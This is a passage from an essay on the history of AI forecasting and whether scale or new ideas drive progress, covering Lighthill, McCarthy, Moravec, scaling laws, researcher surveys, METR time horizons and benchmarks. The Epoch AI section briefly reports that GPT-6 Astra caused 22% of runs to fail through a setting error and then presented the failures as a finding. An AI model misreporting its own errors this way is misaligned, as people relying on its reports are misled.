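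Faster computers help little against the combinatorial explosion. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *n* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 35ⁿ positions. A computer 1,000 times as fast can look only about two moves further ahead, because 35² is 1,225. Lighthill concluded that the explosion quickly cancelled any gain in computing power. In his view, programs succeeded only when people built detailed knowledge of the subject into them, so AI should split into specialised fields.

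John McCarthy, who named the field, answered in a *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They usually used the word *heuristic* to mean a way of reducing it. In chess, for example, programs can skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, this cuts the effective number of choices per move from 35 to about 6, and a computer a thousand times faster can then look about four moves further ahead. McCarthy had also bet the Scottish player David Levy £250 that programs would beat strong players by 1978. He lost the bet, but computers eventually won by combining search with speed.

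Deep learning refuted much of Lighthill's advice. He saw no realistic hope of computers reading handwriting, and thought they could learn to recognise spoken words only from tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Neural networks were reading handwritten bank cheques by the 1990s and now transcribe ordinary speech. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without the human knowledge of positions that Lighthill thought essential. These systems use general methods and get their detailed knowledge from data or experience.

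But he was right that faster computers would not make general theorem-proving and problem-solving work by search alone. He also reported that people who had studied the work commonly believed, correctly, that nobody would build general learning systems with large stores of knowledge in the twentieth century. The scientists who wrote to him predicting human-scale intelligence in the 1980s were wrong.

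### McCarthy's price

McCarthy's reply to Lighthill treated AI as a hard scientific problem. In a memo on government funding, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a development programme likely to produce it by a given time. Since at least the end of 1972 he had estimated that it would take "between five years and five hundred years", and by 1977 he was also estimating what resources it would need.

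People quote McCarthy's estimate of what AI needed in several forms. The earliest that Muehlhauser found is from a 1977 article, in which McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins" and three-tenths of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming before the project. Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* gives a longer version, dated 1978, that adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. In 1984 McCarthy told Johnson that a single brilliant idea might be enough, in which case "all we lack is one Einstein", but that slow progress like that of genetics was more likely.

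The joke clearly puts the need for insight before the need for scale, but its proportions were badly off. Three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's cost would be roughly $10 billion today, and technology companies now spend tens of times that much each year on data centres, most of them for AI.

In a later talk, McCarthy (2004) asked whether computers 1,000 times faster, more hand-written facts of the same kind, or bigger neural networks would be enough for human-level AI, and answered "No". He thought neural networks should work eventually, but only if researchers took a more general approach. Bigger networks have since done far more than his answer suggests, but they also needed new ideas such as the Transformer, so he was not entirely wrong.

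### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the opposite view to McCarthy's. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he tried to work out how much computing power the brain has:

1. The retina, whose nerve cells detect edges and movement, does work that a computer could match with about a billion calculations a second.
2. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, and about 100,000 times its volume. Moravec compromised on a factor of 10,000.
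3. The brain therefore needs about 10¹³ calculations a second.

Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the computing power of the human brain before 2010, and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030. He forecast human-level machines in about 2028. In the collection he studied, Muehlhauser counted only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three were based on comparing trends in computing power with the brain.

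The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec had forecast. By 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 could do 10¹³ simple calculations a second. But the card did not make a home computer as intelligent as its owner, because Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and training a neural network takes vastly more. His method still has an advantage over most of the others, because computing power did matter a great deal and grew steadily enough for him to predict when it would be available. The date he forecast for machine intelligence is still about two years away.

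### What neural networks lacked

Most researchers once thought that neural networks were flawed in principle. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that simple networks could not compute certain functions, and funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing. The psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested in 1949 that learning strengthens the connections between nerve cells that are active together. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy wrote that nobody now believed the gaps in Hebb's ideas could be filled "without adding something much larger than the original work".

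An idea was indeed missing. Researchers could train a network with one layer of adjustable connections, but had no good way to train several. *Backpropagation*, which became widely known in 1986, solved this by working backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection had contributed to it.

But the idea alone would not have been enough in Minsky's day. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network that classified photographs with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the next-best entry in that year's contest. Training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The IBM 704 could do about 12,000 operations a second, so the same training would have taken it more than a million years.

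The 2012 network closely resembled one that Yann LeCun, then at Bell Laboratories, had built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes.

| | LeCun's network, 1989 | Toronto network, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 10,000 | 60 million |
| Training images | About 7,300 | 1.2 million |

The Toronto team added some new techniques, including a simpler type of artificial nerve cell that trained much faster. They also wrote that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and bigger data sets. Neural networks lacked both an idea and resources in 1969, but by the 1990s they mainly lacked resources. Many researchers still thought the idea was the problem, because small networks trained on small data sets gave mediocre results. Much of the missing computing power later came from graphics chips that companies had designed for video games.

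### Marks for the early diagnoses

| Forecaster | Diagnosis | Mark | Date | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Programs that learn are missing; computers are nearly good enough | Partly right | About 2000 | Wrong |
| Simon, 1957 | The known approach will do | Wrong | Chess champion by 1967 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1961–67 | More memory and better programs may do | Wrong | Within a generation | Wrong |
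| Good, 1962 | A small artificial brain, then a bigger one | Mostly right | 1978 | Wrong |
| Shannon, 1961–63 | A new kind of machine is missing, and networks are far too small | Right | Networks not before the 1970s or 1980s | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | The whole approach is wrong | Mostly right | None | Blank |
| Lighthill, 1972 | Only specialised programs will work | Partly right | Not before 2000 | Right |
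| McCarthy, 1977 | Great ideas first, then a modest project | Partly right | 5 to 500 years | Blank |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power is missing | Partly right | About 2028 | Not yet known |

McCarthy's date is blank because almost no outcome could prove his forecast wrong. The sceptics did better than the optimists on both counts, though their dates were easier to get right, since a forecast of "not soon" only had to hold for a few decades. Shannon's mark is the most impressive because he said what kind of machine was missing long before anybody could build a useful one.

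### Surveys of whether scale is enough

After 2020, when language models began to improve steadily with size, researchers started asking each other whether scale was all that was missing. In mid-2022, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who work on language and computers, 327 of whom had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. One question was whether respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field.

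Only 17% of respondents agreed. They had also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, and the average guess was 47%. Anyone judging the field's opinion from conversations would have thought belief in scaling was nearly three times as common as it was.

The survey was held months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The minority's view looks much stronger now, because larger language models are now used for most of the field's practical tasks. But the statement covers a whole century, and the models also improved through new kinds of training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers. Whether these count as existing techniques depends on how strictly one reads the statement.

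In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. In the survey, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The two survey results are not comparable, because solving language problems is a lower bar than AGI. In both surveys, someone who thinks current models need one more idea as large as the Transformer would give the same answer as someone who thinks the whole approach is a dead end. Academics may prefer to believe that ideas matter most, because few of them have enough computing power to work on scale. People at AI companies have the opposite incentive.

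### Five researchers on what is still missing

Interviews separate these views better than surveys do. Sutskever, who helped to build the 2012 network and later co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but is less useful in a job than one who practised for 100 hours. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

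Richard Sutton is a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have always beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Many people took this as an argument for scaling language models, but Sutton disagreed in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He thinks language models also depend on human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He also thinks they have no real goal and do not keep learning from the results of their actions, and that AI must start from a method that keeps learning this way.

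LeCun wants AI to learn how the physical world behaves. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds *world models*, which predict the consequences of actions. He argues that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as there is in all the text used to train a large language model, about 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes each second. He concludes that text alone is too narrow a source. He also thinks predicting every detail of a video is hopeless, so the model should predict a simplified description of what happens next.

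In January 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering questions about this correctly. Like Bar-Hillel with his box-in-the-pen example, LeCun had underestimated how much of the world people describe in writing. One failed example does not refute his diagnosis, but it shows that critics' intuitions about what text leaves out are unreliable.

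Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he guessed that AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs as big as the Transformer.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, thinks the least is missing. In a 2011 interview he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, close to Moravec's date, and in 2025 he repeated that estimate for what he calls minimal AGI. He has named weaknesses such as poor memory of particular events and difficulty learning continuously, but he sees plausible ways to fix them, some through better data and others through design changes.

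| Researcher | Is scale enough? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | No | A way to generalise as well as people do |
| Sutton | No | Learning from experience, with goals |
| LeCun | No | Models that predict the physical world |
| Hassabis | Possibly | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs |
| Legg | Nearly | Memory and continuous learning, with known ways forward |

All five accept that larger models will improve, but they disagree about whether the remaining weaknesses will shrink as the models grow, so further progress alone cannot settle the matter. Their business interests match their views, since Sutskever and LeCun have raised money to pursue new ideas, while Hassabis and Legg work for a company that can afford enormous scale. LeCun's example about the table was wrong, but useful because others could check it. A forecaster who wants to be judged before AGI arrives would also have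 to make a checkable prediction, by naming a task that the known approach would still fail at by a given date and with a given amount of computing power.

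## Measurements that separate computing power from ideas in AI

Since 2020, researchers have tried to measure how far scale alone will take a language model. They plot how much a fixed method improves with more computing power, and how much computing power a better method saves. Together, these measurements come close to a swap test for software that people can still run.

### What scaling laws predict

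A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next word or piece of a word. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls smoothly as computing power increases. This relationship, called a *scaling law*, is *L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^α, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the number of operations used in training, *C*₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A loss of 3 falls to 2.67, which raises the typical probability the model gives the correct next token from 5% to 7%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computing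 power.

A DeepMind group revised the law in 2022 with the rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The calculation, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) summarises, runs as follows:

1. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* words takes about 6*ND* operations.
2. The model's loss is *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ. The second term shrinks as the model grows, the third shrinks as the text grows, and *E* is a floor that remains.
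3. With a fixed budget, the developer looks for the division between *N* and *D* with the lowest total.
4. The exponents *a* and *b* are nearly equal, so the best division enlarges the model and the text together, each in proportion to √*C*.

A hundredfold increase in computation should then go into a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. Under the 2020 rule, the model would have been about 29 times as large, with only 3½ times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of the company's previous model and was trained on more than four times as much text. It performed better with about the same amount of computation.

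With these laws, a developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. The fusion planners of 1976 had nothing so reliable for their tokamaks. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the curves hold only over a finite range. Each curve also describes one method, so it cannot show what a different method would do.

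Loss is also limited as a measure because it averages over all kinds of text. Few sentences are proofs, so a model could learn to prove theorems while its average loss barely moved. A smooth curve is not evidence of growing understanding either. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports such curves for small Transformers that learned to predict the next step of a random walk on a random network of 8,000 points. To conclude from a scaling law that only scale is missing, a forecaster has to assume that a model would reach general intelligence at some achievable loss, and nobody knows what that loss would be.

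### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually express the value of an idea as the computing power it saves. A method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computing power has a multiplier of 10, and *effective compute* is the actual computing power times the multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate, based on hundreds of past language models, that better methods contributed more than four powers of ten to effective compute over a decade and computing power contributed seven. By that estimate, ideas supplied a little over a third of the progress.

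The count assumes that an idea saves the same proportion at every scale. Suppose an idea saves a factor of 10 on small budgets and 100 on large ones, and that budgets grow a thousandfold. The total gain is a factor of 100,000. If the idea comes first, it contributes a factor of 10 and the growth in budgets contributes 10,000. If the growth comes first, it contributes 1,000 and the idea contributes 100. Counted in powers of ten, the idea's share is 20% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same technology.

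Most of the measured gains seem to come from ideas that save more computing power as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that two such ideas, the Transformer and the 2022 scaling rule, account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 budgets. That figure relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments. If it is roughly right, a field whose computing budget had stopped growing in 2015 would have gained much less from the same ideas.

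*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates the effects of computing power and better methods using test scores instead of loss. In one version of its calculation, based on Meta's first LLaMA models, the score rises by 0.18 each time computing power grows 2.7-fold. Better methods add 0.30 a year, the same gain as multiplying computing power by *e*^(0.30/0.18), or about 5, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 10. The paper reports having too little data to test whether the gain from better methods depends on scale.

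More recently, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Cotra's summary of the findings, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's own contribution to the research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

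Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, points out that because computing power is not growing any faster, overall progress can double only if progress in methods more than doubles. If methods normally supply a share *s* of the growth, they have to speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/*s*. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a share between two-thirds and one-half. The older estimate's share of 4 in 11 would require a factor of 3.75. Estimates of how much AI is now helping therefore depend on how past progress is divided between methods and computing power.

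In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the forecaster Tom Davidson accepts that researchers have become much more productive without running out of computing power for experiments. He thinks a shortage could still hold them back later, especially if the value of many new methods can be seen only at larger scales.

### The brain as a yardstick

Scaling laws do not reveal how much computing power would be enough, so some forecasters have looked for the figure in biology. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of that year. The lowest of the report's anchors was what a brain does while a person grows up:

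1. A brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.
2. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds.
3. A childhood and education therefore take about 10²⁴ operations.

The highest anchor, about 10⁴¹, was the computation done by all nervous systems over the evolution that led to humans. Even if training computation grew tenfold every year, it would take 17 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest. Cotra spread probabilities across these and several anchors in between, added forecasts of prices, spending and better methods, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

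Meta's Llama 3.1 passed the lowest anchor in 2024, using 40 times as many operations. Kokotajlo's data on aircraft engines suggested that flight came soon after engines matched bird muscle, and he wanted to use a similar milestone for AI, a network as large as a brain and trained for as long as a lifetime. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so Llama 3.1 was about 250 times too small. Kokotajlo deliberately left the definitions of size and training time vague, which is reasonable in an exploratory essay, but nobody can score a milestone that has been reached by one measure but not by another.

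Kokotajlo's criticism of the sceptics is more useful than the milestone. Sceptics often argue that transformative AI must be far off because brains have some property that nobody knows how to give to AI. Kokotajlo replies that evolution would have made brains complicated and efficient even if a simple, oversized network could do the same work. Similarly, aeroplanes fly without flapping, though they use far more energy than birds. Sceptics therefore have to show both that transformative AI needs the property and that developers will not find it soon after they have enough scale.

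According to Kokotajlo, scale can substitute for ideas in two ways. Researchers can use more computing power to search for ideas, and a larger system can succeed with cruder ones. The second claim means that more designs would work with more computing power, so a working one would be easier to find, though enlarging a particular failed design might still not make it work. This claim is plausible, but it does not specify when a working design would be found.

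### No agreed finishing line

Lawson could calculate what a fusion plasma had to achieve because physicists agreed on what counted as success, but researchers do not agree on what counts as general intelligence. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. An AI can meet it without being able to do most jobs.

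Combined scores do not solve the problem, because they depend on what goes into them. On the research group Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. For software engineering alone, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable.

The nearest thing AI has to fusion's triple product is METR's *time horizon*. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how researchers calculate it:

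1. They record how long skilled people take to complete each of many tasks.
2. They estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time gets longer.
3. The time horizon is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time.

A forecaster can plot METR's time horizons year by year, and their growth rate seems reliable. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a plausible error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

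Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two steps are the same size on the chart. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which gives some support for extending the recent trend.

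The chart may also overstate what models do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates derived from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Unlike the triple product, the time horizon also has no known value at which the goal is reached. A month might be enough, or no length might be enough if the tasks do not test the missing ability.

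### Three abilities that critics said needed new ideas

Even without a defined endpoint, a scorer can check narrower claims. Between 2019 and 2025, critics named abilities they thought scale would not produce, and three of these are specific enough to score.

The first is mathematical reasoning. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published 12,500 competition problems, of which the largest models they tried solved fewer than 7%. They calculated that enlarging the models would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning, and expected researchers to need new algorithms. A year later Google's Minerva solved half of the problems. It was a very large model with extra training on mathematical text, and it wrote out its steps. Most of that improvement came from scale and data, so Hendrycks and colleagues had underestimated both. Later gains came largely from reinforcement learning.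 OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has helped solve long-open problems. The page credits large investments in both ordinary training and reinforcement learning.

The second ability is completing long tasks. In 2023 LeCun argued that language models were doomed to fail at them because errors pile up. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, the chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake, but current models routinely run their code, read the error message and try again.

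The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) estimated in January that the long-run doubling time was about 196 days, or six and a half months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, later reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

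Forecasters who relied on the trend did fairly well. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so it does not show that the forecast was right.

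Work that nobody can check automatically has improved less. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and they were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

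Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. AI also falls short on paid work, but the gap is shrinking. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of real freelance projects that AI completed to a professional's standard rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Some of the rise came from better software around the models.

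The third ability is learning on the job, which covers two things. One is learning something new quickly. In 2019 the software engineer François Chollet published a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and argued that skill acquired from huge amounts of training data is not intelligence. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, solved about 5% in 2024. That December OpenAI's o3, trained by reinforcement learning to reason, solved about 76%. GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on the third version of the test, which uses unfamiliar games.

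The other is keeping what one has learned, which Sutton thinks language models cannot do. A model normally carries lessons from one job to the next only as written notes it can read later. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style, but it still produced a cluttered chart that an Epoch designer would have simplified. A new employee would probably have needed a few corrections and then remembered them.

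*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests how well models learn within one job. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each contestant proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the contestant used the results to choose the next experiment, with a limit of 40 hours on one graphics chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. It typically matched the expert's result in less than half the computing time. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

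However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, checkable results and gave them to the contestants, so the test does not measure the ability to pick a good problem. The gains also came from optimisation rather than novel ideas. Each run started from scratch, so no model could apply what it had learned on one problem to another.

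| Ability | Critics' diagnosis | What supplied it by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | New algorithms are missing | Scale first, then a new training method |
| Long tasks with checkable results | Errors will pile up | Mainly a new training method |
| Long tasks that need judgement | The same | Neither yet, though models are improving |
| Learning a new rule quickly | More training data will not do | Mainly a new training method |
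| Keeping what it has learned | A different way of learning is missing | Neither yet |

Scale alone supplied some abilities that critics had ruled out, such as LeCun's example of the object on the table. The accompanying table lists harder cases.

### Is reinforcement learning an insight or a scale-up?

The answer determines who gets credit for most of that table. In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model attempts a problem many times, writing out its steps. A program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The ingredients were already known, as Turing had suggested teaching machines with reward and punishment in 1950, and by 2022 researchers knew that models did better when they wrote out their steps.

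Two OpenAI models happen to provide half of a swap test. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time but had not been trained to reason. On a 2024 exam for strong American high school math students, it got 37% of the answers right, while o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, got 87%. Scaling up the old method did not match the new one, which points to a missing insight.

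The other half depends on which old resources the scorer picks. A model learns from its successes, so it has to solve some problems before the training can begin. Collecting a hundred successes takes about 2,000 attempts if the model succeeds once in 20 tries, but 100 million if it succeeds once in a million. On hard problems, the models of 2019 were closer to one in a million, so the method would have failed on them. It would probably have worked on the best models of early 2023, about eighteen months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

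A forecaster who said in 2023 that a new method was missing was right, but one who said the same in 2019 should have added that scale was missing too. Since 2024, developers have mostly been scaling up the new method. They could increase spending on it quickly because it started as a small part of their training budgets. They cannot keep doing so for long once it takes up most of the budget, so some of the recent speed may be temporary.

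The method also needs work that can be checked. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can grade the answer. Nobody has an equally cheap and reliable way to grade a research plan or a graphic design. The obstacle is scale if developers can solve this by paying experts to grade far more work, but they need another idea if expert grading is too slow or too inconsistent.

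### A worked forecast

The figures below are invented to show how much a forecast date depends on whether scale or an insight is missing. Suppose scale is enough with probability *p*, in which case developers will succeed within five years. Otherwise, somebody has to find an insight, which happens with probability *r* in any year and brings success at once. The chance of success within five years is then *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)⁵).

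| Chance that scale is enough | Insight at 5% a year | Insight at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 74% |
| 50% | 61% | 84% |
| 80% | 85% | 93% |

When insights arrive slowly, the forecast depends mostly on the diagnosis, and two forecasters who disagree about it will give 38% and 85%. Faster insights narrow that gap to 74% and 93%. A longer forecast also narrows it, because an insight with a 5% chance of arriving each year has a 64% chance of arriving within twenty years. If developers needed two years to turn an insight into a working system, only insights from the first three years would count, and the middle column would fall to 31%, 57% and 83%.

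People who argue about whether scale is enough often leave *r* unstated, but AI may now be changing it. Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. The probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the three-month doubling continues. It also treats skill at choosing experiments on a set problem as if it were skill at finding missing ideas, and TasteVal did not test the latter.

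In the worked forecast, five years without success would prove that scale was not enough, and every forecaster would then have to rely on *r*. Real forecasts are rarely settled so clearly, because supporters of scale can reply that the largest model was still too small unless they said beforehand what size would be enough. When TFTR fell short of breakeven, fusion planners could likewise reply that the machine was too small.
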